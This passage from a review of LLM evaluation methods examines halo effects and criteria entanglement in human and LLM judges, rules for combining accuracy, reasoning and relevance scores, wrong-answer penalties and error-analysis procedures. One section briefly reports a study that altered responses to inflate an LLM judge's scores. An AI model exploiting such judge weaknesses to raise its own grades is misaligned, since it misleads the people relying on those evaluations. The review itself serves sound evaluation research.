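Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested how often people notice bad reasoning. They showed each of 800 people a picture, a description of a situation, and an AI's moral judgement with its reasoning trace. Most traces had one planted error. People reported an error in 69% of the traces with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the traces that had none.

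A confident tone made people less likely to report an error but didn't change how much they agreed with the judgement or trusted the system. People who agreed with the judgement tended to trust the system more (a correlation of 0.82) and were less likely to report an error (−0.29). They may check reasoning less carefully when they like the conclusion, or finding an error may make them doubt the conclusion. Moral judgements have no agreed right answer, so the study can't show how raters behave when they know the facts.

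If raters do look harder for flaws in answers they believe are wrong, they can create a correlation from nothing. Take 200 answers, 60 with factual errors and 50 with reasoning flaws, where the two are independent. There are then 15 flaws in the factually wrong answers and 35 in the others. Suppose a rater notices 80% of the flaws in the factually wrong answers but only 40% in the rest:

| | Reported flaw | No reported flaw | Total |
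|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| No factual error | 14 | 126 | 140 |
| Total | 26 | 174 | 200 |

Phi rises from 0 to 0.14 and the odds ratio from 1 to 2.25. Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge this kind of risk in their physics study.

### Do LLM judges separate the criteria?

An LLM judge that scores several criteria at once may give them all similar scores. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studied Arena-Hard Auto, a test of 500 difficult user questions. Four LLM judges compared answers with those of a baseline model. In a single reply, each judge scored correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style from 1 to 5 and gave an overall verdict. Averaged over the judges, the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria.

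A correlation of 0.93 is hard to get from single scores. GPT-4o-mini, one of the four judges here, had a reliability of 0.58 in the results reported earlier, which would limit the correlation between two of its scores to 0.58 if their errors were unrelated. To reach 0.93, the scores would need to share many errors or be averaged over many answers. Averages for whole models can also correlate strongly because some models are better at everything. The 0.93 is therefore not comparable with correlations across individual answers, and it doesn't measure halo by itself.

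In the simplest version of the halo effect, a general impression determines every score, so the five criteria should predict the overall verdict well. They left 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts unexplained, but between 71% and 90% of the variation in DeepSeek-R1-32B's. The DeepSeek result fits poorly with this version of the effect. Its verdicts must have depended largely on something other than the criteria, or been inconsistent.

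Feuer and colleagues also had the criteria scored one at a time. The scores changed considerably but the ranking of the models didn't, so they concluded that scoring all the criteria together hadn't caused the problem. But the ranking could stay the same even if the correlations between criteria within individual answers changed. None of the five criteria was relevance or reasoning quality, so the study doesn't show whether scores for those would also merge with scores for correctness.

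*Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *criteria entanglement* for the tendency to give similar scores on different criteria. Li and colleagues altered responses to exploit this tendency, then counted how often a judge's score rose by more than a set amount. In creative writing, this happened 14 to 26 percentage points more often than with unaltered responses. In role-playing, the difference ranged from 6 percentage points less often to 13 more often. The role-playing judges deducted points for specific faults under each criterion, which the researchers think made the criteria easier to keep separate.

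This measures how easily someone can raise a judge's score, so it is only indirect evidence about correlations. A second experiment shows more plainly what a judge can miss. The researchers gave a judge role-play dialogues with up to 20 known faults. When it assessed all the criteria together, the judge never reported more than about 15 faults. When it assessed them one at a time, this limit disappeared, but the judge reported one or two faults even in dialogues that had none.

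Criteria can influence each other without the scores becoming more alike. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared a judge's verdict on each criterion alone with its verdict on the same criterion in a list. On medical conversations with up to ten yes/no criteria each, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict 88.7% of the time, but all of its verdicts matched for only 36% of the conversations. The lower figure follows from the first because, if changes were independent, ten criteria would all match about 30% of the time.

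Random variation can't explain the changes, because the judges agreed with themselves at least 98% of the time when they repeated the same task. Changing the order of the criteria could also change a verdict. So an accuracy score may depend on whether the judge has to score relevance in the same reply. These results don't show whether the verdicts converge, so the changes could raise or lower a correlation.

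### Judges and trained people grading the same essays

High correlations between criteria don't prove that a judge has a halo problem, because good answers can be good in several ways. In the best attempt to separate these two explanations, Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English, following a plan registered before data collection.

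The audit measured halo by checking whether a judge that gave an essay a higher mark than expected on one criterion also did so on the others. The expected mark allowed for the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the criterion. On the Portuguese essays, the ordinary correlations between criteria ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across judges, but the correlations between differences from the expected marks ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Much of the ordinary correlation therefore came from real differences between essays.

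The planned comparison suggested that the judges had more halo than people. Their leftover correlation averaged 0.264, while the figure for trained human raters was 0.148. But the judges had graded the Portuguese essays and the people had graded English ones, on different criteria. Sunkavalli then had the judges grade two of the English sets on the same criteria as the human raters:

| Essay set | Range across judges | Median judge | Human raters |
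|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone person in either set. This reverses the result of the planned analysis, but it comes from an exploratory check that Sunkavalli added after a reviewer pointed out the mismatch. The figures also depend heavily on the statistical model. The same human raters had values of 0.00 to 0.26 when the model included only people, and 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included the judges. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved.

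LLM judges may still have halo, but the comparison shows that trained people may have just as much, so replacing an LLM judge with a single human rater won't necessarily remove it. In a further test on six cheaper models, scoring each criterion in a separate request cut the median leftover correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. This is fairly direct evidence that scoring the criteria together creates part of the correlation, at least for essays.

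Differences in severity between judges can also create a correlation. On the Portuguese essays, the average marks of the most lenient and harshest judges were 219 points apart on a scale of 1,000, although all 12 judges ranked the essays about equally well by human standards. Suppose two judges each grade half of a set of answers, and one scores both accuracy and reasoning two points lower than the other. If each judge's accuracy and reasoning scores are uncorrelated, with a standard deviation of 1, the correlation in the combined set is 0.50. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the essay marks by 133 points, so a study that changed versions halfway through could find a correlation between criteria that was caused by the change rather than by the answers.

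### How grading can create one correlation and hide another

Halo and random error push the correlation between accuracy and reasoning scores in opposite directions. In a simple model, each score is the sum of the answer's true quality on that criterion, the rater's general impression, and random error. If the true quality on each criterion has a variance of 1:

Measured correlation = (c + h) ÷ (1 + h + e)

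Here c is the true correlation, h is the variance of the general impression, and e is the variance of the random error. The model assumes that the impression is unrelated to the true qualities and affects both scores equally.

| True correlation (c) | Impression (h) | Random error (e) | Measured correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 |

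In the first row, halo creates a correlation between unrelated qualities. In the last row, halo and random error partly cancel, so the measured correlation is closer to the true one than it would be with random error alone. A plausible measured correlation therefore doesn't show that the ratings are good. Correcting the correlation for low reliability could make it less accurate, because halo gives the two scores related errors.

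A relevance score that disregards truth can't penalize an answer for factual errors, so it avoids one source of false correlation. But if it gives nearly every answer a high mark, or varies mainly with wording, it can hide a real tendency for inaccurate answers to drift off topic. Human relevance ratings can instead exaggerate the correlation, since a rater who has noticed a false statement may lower the relevance score as well.

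The earlier medical studies show how much the choice of raters could matter. The study of digestive diseases by Yang and colleagues found almost no association within models. Separate panels gave the two labels, so no single rater's impression could link them. The dental study found a very strong correlation, but the same evaluators scored both accuracy and relevance. The two studies used different tasks and compared different pairs of scores, so the difference between their results can't be used to estimate the halo effect. To estimate it, researchers would need to grade the same answers twice, once with each rater scoring every criterion and once with a separate rater for each criterion.

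## How should an evaluation treat answers that are relevant but wrong?

People choosing between models usually want a single score for each model, so an evaluation that grades accuracy, reasoning and relevance separately needs a rule for combining the grades. The rule matters most for answers that are relevant but wrong, because they score high on relevance and low on accuracy.

### What happens when we average the scores

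Here are three invented answers, with each score on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Answer | Accuracy | Reasoning | Relevance | Mean | Minimum | Accuracy gate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.4 | 0 |

The mean puts A ahead of B, even though A gets most of its facts wrong. B is 0.6 ahead on accuracy, but A is ahead by 0.2 on reasoning and 0.5 on relevance. A small change in the weights would reverse the order. With equal weights, accuracy counts for 33% of the total, and B would win if it counted for more than about 37%.

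Averaging could mislead in the same way with real scores. If we ranked the 15 models in the Colombian law study by the mean of relevance and correctness, Qwen2.5 72B would be fifth, although it came twelfth for correctness. It would rank above GLM 5.2, which had a higher correctness score (0.389 compared with 0.340).

The minimum avoids this by using each answer's lowest score as its overall score. A *gate* is a condition that an answer must meet before its other scores count. The gate in the table gives 0 to any answer with an accuracy below 0.5 and gives every other answer the mean of its scores. Both rules rank B above A.

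### What a gate loses

A gate gives no credit for partly right answers. C is twice as accurate as A, but both get 0. That may be reasonable for a question about a drug dose, where a half-right answer could do as much harm as a wrong one. It makes less sense for a long legal analysis that gets four of its ten points right.

The results also depend heavily on where the evaluator puts the threshold. In the Colombian study, a gate at a correctness of 0.3 would pass about 61% of the answers, and a gate at 0.7 would pass about 6%. Small grading errors can also change whether an answer passes. If an answer's true accuracy is 0.55 and the grader's scores vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.1, the answer will fail a gate at 0.5 about 31% of the time. If the evaluator averaged the answer's scores instead of using a gate, the same errors would shift its total only slightly.

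A cap is a compromise. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of AI agents that write code, uses both gates and caps. Each of its 100 tasks has a list of criteria with weights that add up to 1, and some tasks also have "blockers", which are criteria that a solution must meet to get full credit:

- If the solution fails a gate, it scores 0.
- If it passes the gates but fails a blocker, it gets its weighted total or the cap, whichever is lower. The cap might be 0.60, for example.
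- Otherwise, it gets its weighted total.

With a cap of 0.4 for low accuracy, A and C would both score 0.4 and B would still score 0.63. The cap puts the answers in a sensible order without treating A and C as worthless, but it still doesn't distinguish A from C.

Partial credit matters most when a test is hard. Four of the models in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* earned full credit on only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, so all-or-nothing scoring would have made them look almost the same. However, most of the criteria in this test are checks that a computer can run, and LLM judges decide less than 1% of the total weight. An evaluation of free-text answers usually has no such checks for facts, so its gates and caps will be less reliable.

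### FACTS Grounding

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version of FACTS Grounding, a test from Google. It has 1,719 requests, each with a document and an instruction to use only that document. A response counts as accurate only if it addresses the request and the document supports every claim that needs support. Accuracy is judged against the document, so a true statement from elsewhere would fail.

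The test checks relevance because a model can avoid unsupported claims by saying very little. In one example, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the response says only that the company "faced challenges". The document supports that statement, but the user learns nothing from it. The test therefore rejects evasive answers as well as relevant answers with unsupported claims.

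Adding the relevance check lowered the models' average scores by 0.4 to 2.9 percentage points. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 85.8% to 82.9% and lost first place to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which fell from 85.6% to 83.6%. The gap between them was smaller than the margin of error both before and after the check.

The check probably missed many evasive responses. Jacovi and colleagues tested their three LLM judges on 450 responses with known labels, and the judges were right 67% to 70% of the time, compared with 67% for always choosing the more common label. The judges correctly labelled only 19% to 37% of the responses with the rarer label, which was probably "ineligible", since they disqualified few responses in the main test. The check was also lenient because a response failed only if all three judges rejected it.

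Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, introduced a second version in December 2025. It keeps the same requests and both conditions, but uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges. The researchers compared these judges with human ratings of 320 responses. The published rates imply the following counts for whether the document supported the response:

| Judge | Supported responses accepted | Unsupported responses rejected |
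|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 of 252 | 33 of 68 |
| GPT-5 | 183 of 252 | 46 of 68 |

Each model's score is the average across the two judges. If the judges' error rates were the same for every model, a model that never went beyond the document would score only about 78%. The highest score Cheng and colleagues report is 74.2%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A strict gate can therefore make good models look worse than they are, and the scores are safer for comparing models than for estimating how often a model makes an unsupported claim.

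### Rubrics with prerequisites

A rubric is a list of explicit criteria for grading an answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on rubrics for language models. It explains that simply adding up the points can give an answer credit it doesn't deserve, because some criteria make sense only if the answer has met a more basic one.

Suppose a rubric for a legal question gives 0.4 for naming the right article, 0.4 for applying it to the facts, and 0.2 for clarity. An answer names the wrong article but applies it carefully and is clearly written. A lenient judge could give it 0.6. If the rubric gives credit for application only when the article is right, the answer gets 0.2.

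*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) allows a core criterion to be a prerequisite for another core criterion, an additional criterion or a penalty. For example, credit for using evidence well may depend on stating the evidence correctly. Additional criteria and penalties can't be prerequisites for core criteria, so an answer that lacks a refinement can still get credit for its main point.

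Prerequisites work only if the basic criteria can detect a wrong answer. *Rubricon* (2026), a method for writing rubrics automatically, checks whether a response could meet each criterion in full "while still being wrong about the central question". If so, the criterion must carry little weight or be left out. It also advises against criteria that demand a name, number or citation without a source to check it against. A criterion such as "names the judge who wrote the ruling" would reward any judge's name and penalise an honest "I don't know". *KWBench* (2026), a test of professional work, applies a similar check to the whole rubric. Its designers predict the common errors for each task and consider the rubric too easy if a response with those errors would pass the mandatory criteria.

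*GIM* (2026) takes the opposite approach. Each item in its rubrics tests one thing, allows partial credit and doesn't depend on any other item. This is better for diagnosis because a grader can record that an answer reasons well from a false premise, as the reversed-pressure answer does. A prerequisite would hide that good reasoning.

Applying prerequisites too early would also distort any study of which errors occur together. In the invented set of 200 answers, failing all 60 answers with factual errors on reasoning as well would raise phi from 0.50 to 0.85, even though the answers hadn't changed.

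An evaluation can have the benefits of both approaches if it grades every criterion independently, stores those grades, and applies the prerequisites only when it calculates the total. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) describes a way to do this, in which an LLM judge grades the criteria and an ordinary program then combines the grades in an order fixed before anyone sees the responses. Good marks on later criteria can't override a cap, and the judge doesn't have to apply the rules itself.

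### Charging for wrong answers

Gates and prerequisites stop a wrong answer from earning points, but they don't make it worse than "I don't know". A model that lacks a fact therefore still has nothing to lose by guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose a rule that changes this. The instructions for each question state a confidence target, t, and the scores are:

- Right answer: 1 point
- "I don't know": 0 points
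- Wrong answer: −t ÷ (1 − t) points

If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

Expected score = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points:

| Probability of being right | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 | "I don't know" |
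| 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | Either |
| 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60 | Answer |

The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but under its formula a penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of about 0.67. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives 9. A target of 0 is the same as ordinary right-or-wrong scoring.

With this target, the model that picks one of nine judges at random on 90 questions would get about 10 points for its right answers and lose about 240 for the other 80. Its total would be about −230, compared with 0 for a model that answered "I don't know" every time.

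Penalties can also change which of two real models comes out ahead. Another part of the FACTS suite asks 2,104 factual questions that models must answer from memory. Cheng and colleagues report that o3 got 57.0% right and declined 1.9%, while GPT-5 got 55.7% right and declined 13.3%. That leaves about 41.1% wrong for o3 and 31.0% for GPT-5:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
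| 0 | 57.0 | 55.7 |
| 1 (target of 0.5) | 15.9 | 24.7 |
| 3 (target of 0.75) | −66.3 | −37.3 |

GPT-5 takes the lead once the penalty exceeds about 0.13. With a penalty of 3, both models would have scored higher by declining every question, but nobody had told them about a penalty.

Kalai and colleagues think it is important to state the target in the instructions. Some school and university entrance exams already penalise wrong answers and tell candidates so in advance. If the instructions don't give the penalty, a model that often declines to answer will do better at some penalties, and one that often guesses will do better at others. If they do give it, one model can adjust its answers and be the best at every target. Researchers can also check whether a model adjusts properly by asking the same questions with different targets. With a target of 0.9, for instance, more than 90% of the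 answers it gives should be right.

They also want developers to add these targets to existing popular tests. A new hallucination test would have little effect if the main leaderboards continued to reward guessing. Artificial Analysis' net score uses the same penalty as a target of 0.5.

The rule penalizes all wrong answers equally, so a date that is off by a day loses as many points as dangerous medical advice. It needs a single verdict for each answer, which is hard to give for a long one with nine true claims and one false one. It also makes grading errors more harmful. With a target of 0.75, a model loses 4 points instead of 1 when a grader marks a right answer wrong.

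### A procedure for error analysis

A combined score can rank models, but developers also need to know what goes wrong and which faults occur together. The problems described in earlier sections suggest a five-step procedure:

1. Sample both right and wrong answers.
2. Allow several labels for each answer.
3. Grade the facts and the reasoning steps separately.
4. Publish the cross-tabulation.
5. Check the scores against experts.

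When a model is usually right, a random sample will contain few wrong answers, so it makes sense to include extra ones and correct for this afterwards. Suppose a reliable check finds factual errors in 1,000 of 10,000 answers. Reviewers then examine the reasoning in 100 answers with factual errors and 100 without, and find flaws in 60 of the first group and 10 of the second. In this sample, 35% of answers have reasoning flaws and phi is 0.52. In the full set, however, answers without factual errors are nine times as common as answers with them, and weighting for this gives a rate of 15% and a phi of 0.42. The odds ratio is 13.5 either way, so it is the safer figure to report from a sample like this.

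An answer that misreads the question, invents a fact and draws a bad inference should get a separate label for each fault, since a single label would hide that they occurred together. Reviewers can still mark one fault as the main cause if developers need to know what to fix first.

Ideally, different people should grade the facts and the reasoning, so that one person's general impression of an answer can't affect both grades. The person grading the reasoning should assume the stated facts are true and shouldn't know whether the final answer is right. The team also needs a rule for statements like the cold-air answer, which could count as either a false fact or a bad inference. One option is to flag these cases, then calculate the association with and without them.

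**Cross-tabulation.** A study needs to publish only three percentages for two yes/no labels: how often an answer passes each check and how often it passes both. Cheng and colleagues do this in a test of questions about images. A response passes only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing in the image, in common knowledge or in a list of facts written by people. GPT-5 passed the coverage check on 59.9% of questions, the contradiction check on 64.7% and both on 44.1%. We can work out the rest of the table from these figures:

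| | Contradiction | No contradiction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the essential facts | 15.8% | 44.1% | 59.9% |
| Misses essential facts | 19.5% | 20.6% | 40.1% |
| Total | 35.3% | 64.7% | 100% |

If the two faults were independent, they would occur together in 14.2% of the responses, but they did so in 19.5% (phi = 0.23). Some of this overlap comes from the definitions. For example, when a model was asked for a butterfly's genus and named the wrong one, it both missed the essential fact and contradicted it. In the table, 15.8% of GPT-5's responses covered what they needed to but contained a false statement, which the overall score of 44.1% doesn't show.

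**Experts.** LLM judges are least reliable on the questions where a relevant but wrong answer is hardest to spot. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, collected experts' verdicts on 1,200 responses to questions about finance, mathematics and reasoning. They then compared these verdicts with those of LLM judges. The table shows agreement (Cohen's kappa) between GPT-4o and the experts when it graded one response at a time:

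| Questions | No reference answer | Reference written by a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o had answered wrongly | 0.16 | 0.81 |

Without a reference, the judge had little basis for rejecting a convincing wrong answer to a question it couldn't answer itself. A correct reference largely solved the problem. One that GPT-4o wrote and experts checked worked almost as well as one written by a person. But a wrong reference was worse than none. The researchers reviewed 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for a popular test and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer through invalid reasoning.

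Experts therefore need to check the reference answers and a sample of the judge's scores. The sample should include answers to hard questions, because a judge can agree with experts on easy questions and still fail on hard ones. Experts also disagree with each other. Krumdick and colleagues had three annotators grade each response and left out the 14% with no clear verdict.

### One criterion at a time, or the whole rubric?

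An LLM judge can grade a whole rubric in one request or grade each criterion in a separate request. Separate requests should reduce the halo effect, and they roughly halved the leftover correlation between criteria in Sunkavalli's essay experiment. The instructions can help too. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) prompts the judge to assess one criterion and ignore the response's overall quality.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran both methods in September 2026 on 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion from seven existing tests with human ratings. The texts included chemistry answers, medical chatbot replies and student essays. They mainly wanted to find out whether *decision models* could replace LLM judges. A decision model picks from a fixed list of answers and gives a probability for each, but writes no explanation.

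The study's main conclusions were the same whether judges scored separate criteria or whole rubrics. With either method, a decision model could often replace an inexpensive LLM judge, and the two kinds of judge tended to make the same mistakes. But the study wasn't designed to test whether separate requests reduce the halo effect, so it doesn't contradict Sunkavalli's result.

Here is what it cost to grade everything with Jev, a decision model that reads the whole rubric, and with three LLM judges that took one criterion at a time:

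| Judge | Approximate cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | $0.06 | 29 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.80 | 14 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.20 | 105 minutes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.50 | 16 minutes |

Across both methods, the LLM judges cost 16 to 325 times as much as Jev. The cheapest run with separate criteria cost 29 times as much, so the figure of 16 must come from a run with whole rubrics. The cheapest whole-rubric run therefore cost a little over half as much as the cheapest run with separate criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch note that sending a separate request for each criterion multiplies the cost by much less than the number of criteria.

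Even the most expensive judge cost only about 0.4 cents per criterion, and expert time costs far more. In the study by Krumdick and colleagues, each finance question and its reference answer took about an hour to write and check. A cheaper judge is therefore unlikely to save much of the budget in an evaluation that uses experts properly.

A second LLM judge can't replace experts either. When Jev was most confident but wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. On one set of replies from AI assistants, a method that ignored the replies matched the human ratings 60.0% of the time, while the three LLM judges matched them 39.2% to 54.6% of the time.

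### Is a simpler test good enough?

Grading free-text answers may be unnecessary for someone who only wants to know which model is best. In the Colombian study, multiple-choice accuracy ranked the models in almost the same order as free-text correctness (a rank correlation of 0.94). A multiple-choice test needs no LLM judge or rubric, and a computer can mark it instantly.

Detailed rubrics can also make grading worse. Chen and colleagues describe several studies that found problems:

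- Rubrics that a model had generated without quality control reduced GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from 55.6% to 42.9%.
- In another study, giving judges a rubric improved their accuracy only slightly and used more than eight times as much computing power.
- Judges who assessed a whole answer with a detailed rubric did better at spotting omissions than judges who checked one small criterion at a time.
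- On legal tasks, rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.150 with the true order of quality, compared with 0.908 when graders simply compared two answers and chose the better one.

These are good reasons to start with a simple test and to use a rubric only after checking that it improves agreement with experts. But a ranking doesn't show how often answers are wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90.5% of the Colombian multiple-choice questions right, which might lead a lawyer to trust it, but its average correctness on free-text questions was only 0.447. Although the automatic scores were probably too harsh, the legal reviewers also found little use in most of the answers they checked.

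A multiple-choice test also can't show how a model fails, because the model has no chance to cite a real law that doesn't support its claim or give a clear, relevant explanation of the wrong rule. Pairwise comparison can also miss errors, since the better of two answers may still be wrong.

Even the ranking is less certain near the top. Among the five models with the highest free-text scores, the rank correlation with multiple-choice accuracy is 0.60. GPT-5.4 came first of the five on free text and third on multiple choice. Five models are too few to show much. But the high correlation across all 15 comes partly from the large differences between strong and weak models, and a buyer is more likely to be choosing between two strong ones.

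### Which recommendations have researchers tested?

The evidence for these recommendations varies a great deal:

| Recommendation | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Give LLM judges a verified reference answer | Tested: agreement with experts rose for all five judges that Krumdick and colleagues studied |
| Grade each criterion in a separate request | Partly tested: it reduced the correlation between criteria for essays, but made no difference to the conclusions of Rao and Callison-Burch |
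| Require an answer to address the request before its accuracy counts | Partly tested: Jacovi and colleagues measured the effect on scores, and found that their judges were poor at detecting evasive answers |
| Make some criteria prerequisites for others | Mostly argued for: the research that Chen and colleagues describe concerns rewards for training models |
| Use a cap instead of a score of zero | In use for coding tasks, but argued for and not compared with other rules on free-text answers |
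| State a confidence target and penalise wrong answers | Argued for: Kalai and colleagues support it with a calculation, not an experiment |
| Sample right and wrong answers, allow several labels and publish the cross-tabulation | Follows from the arithmetic: without these steps, a study can't measure co-occurrence correctly |

Researchers could test the rules for combining scores without collecting many new answers. The legal reviewers in the Colombian study have already marked which of the answers they checked would be useful to a practising lawyer. If they also rated those answers for accuracy, reasoning and relevance, researchers could calculate a mean, a minimum, a gated score and a capped score for each answer, and see which score best predicts whether a lawyer could use it.
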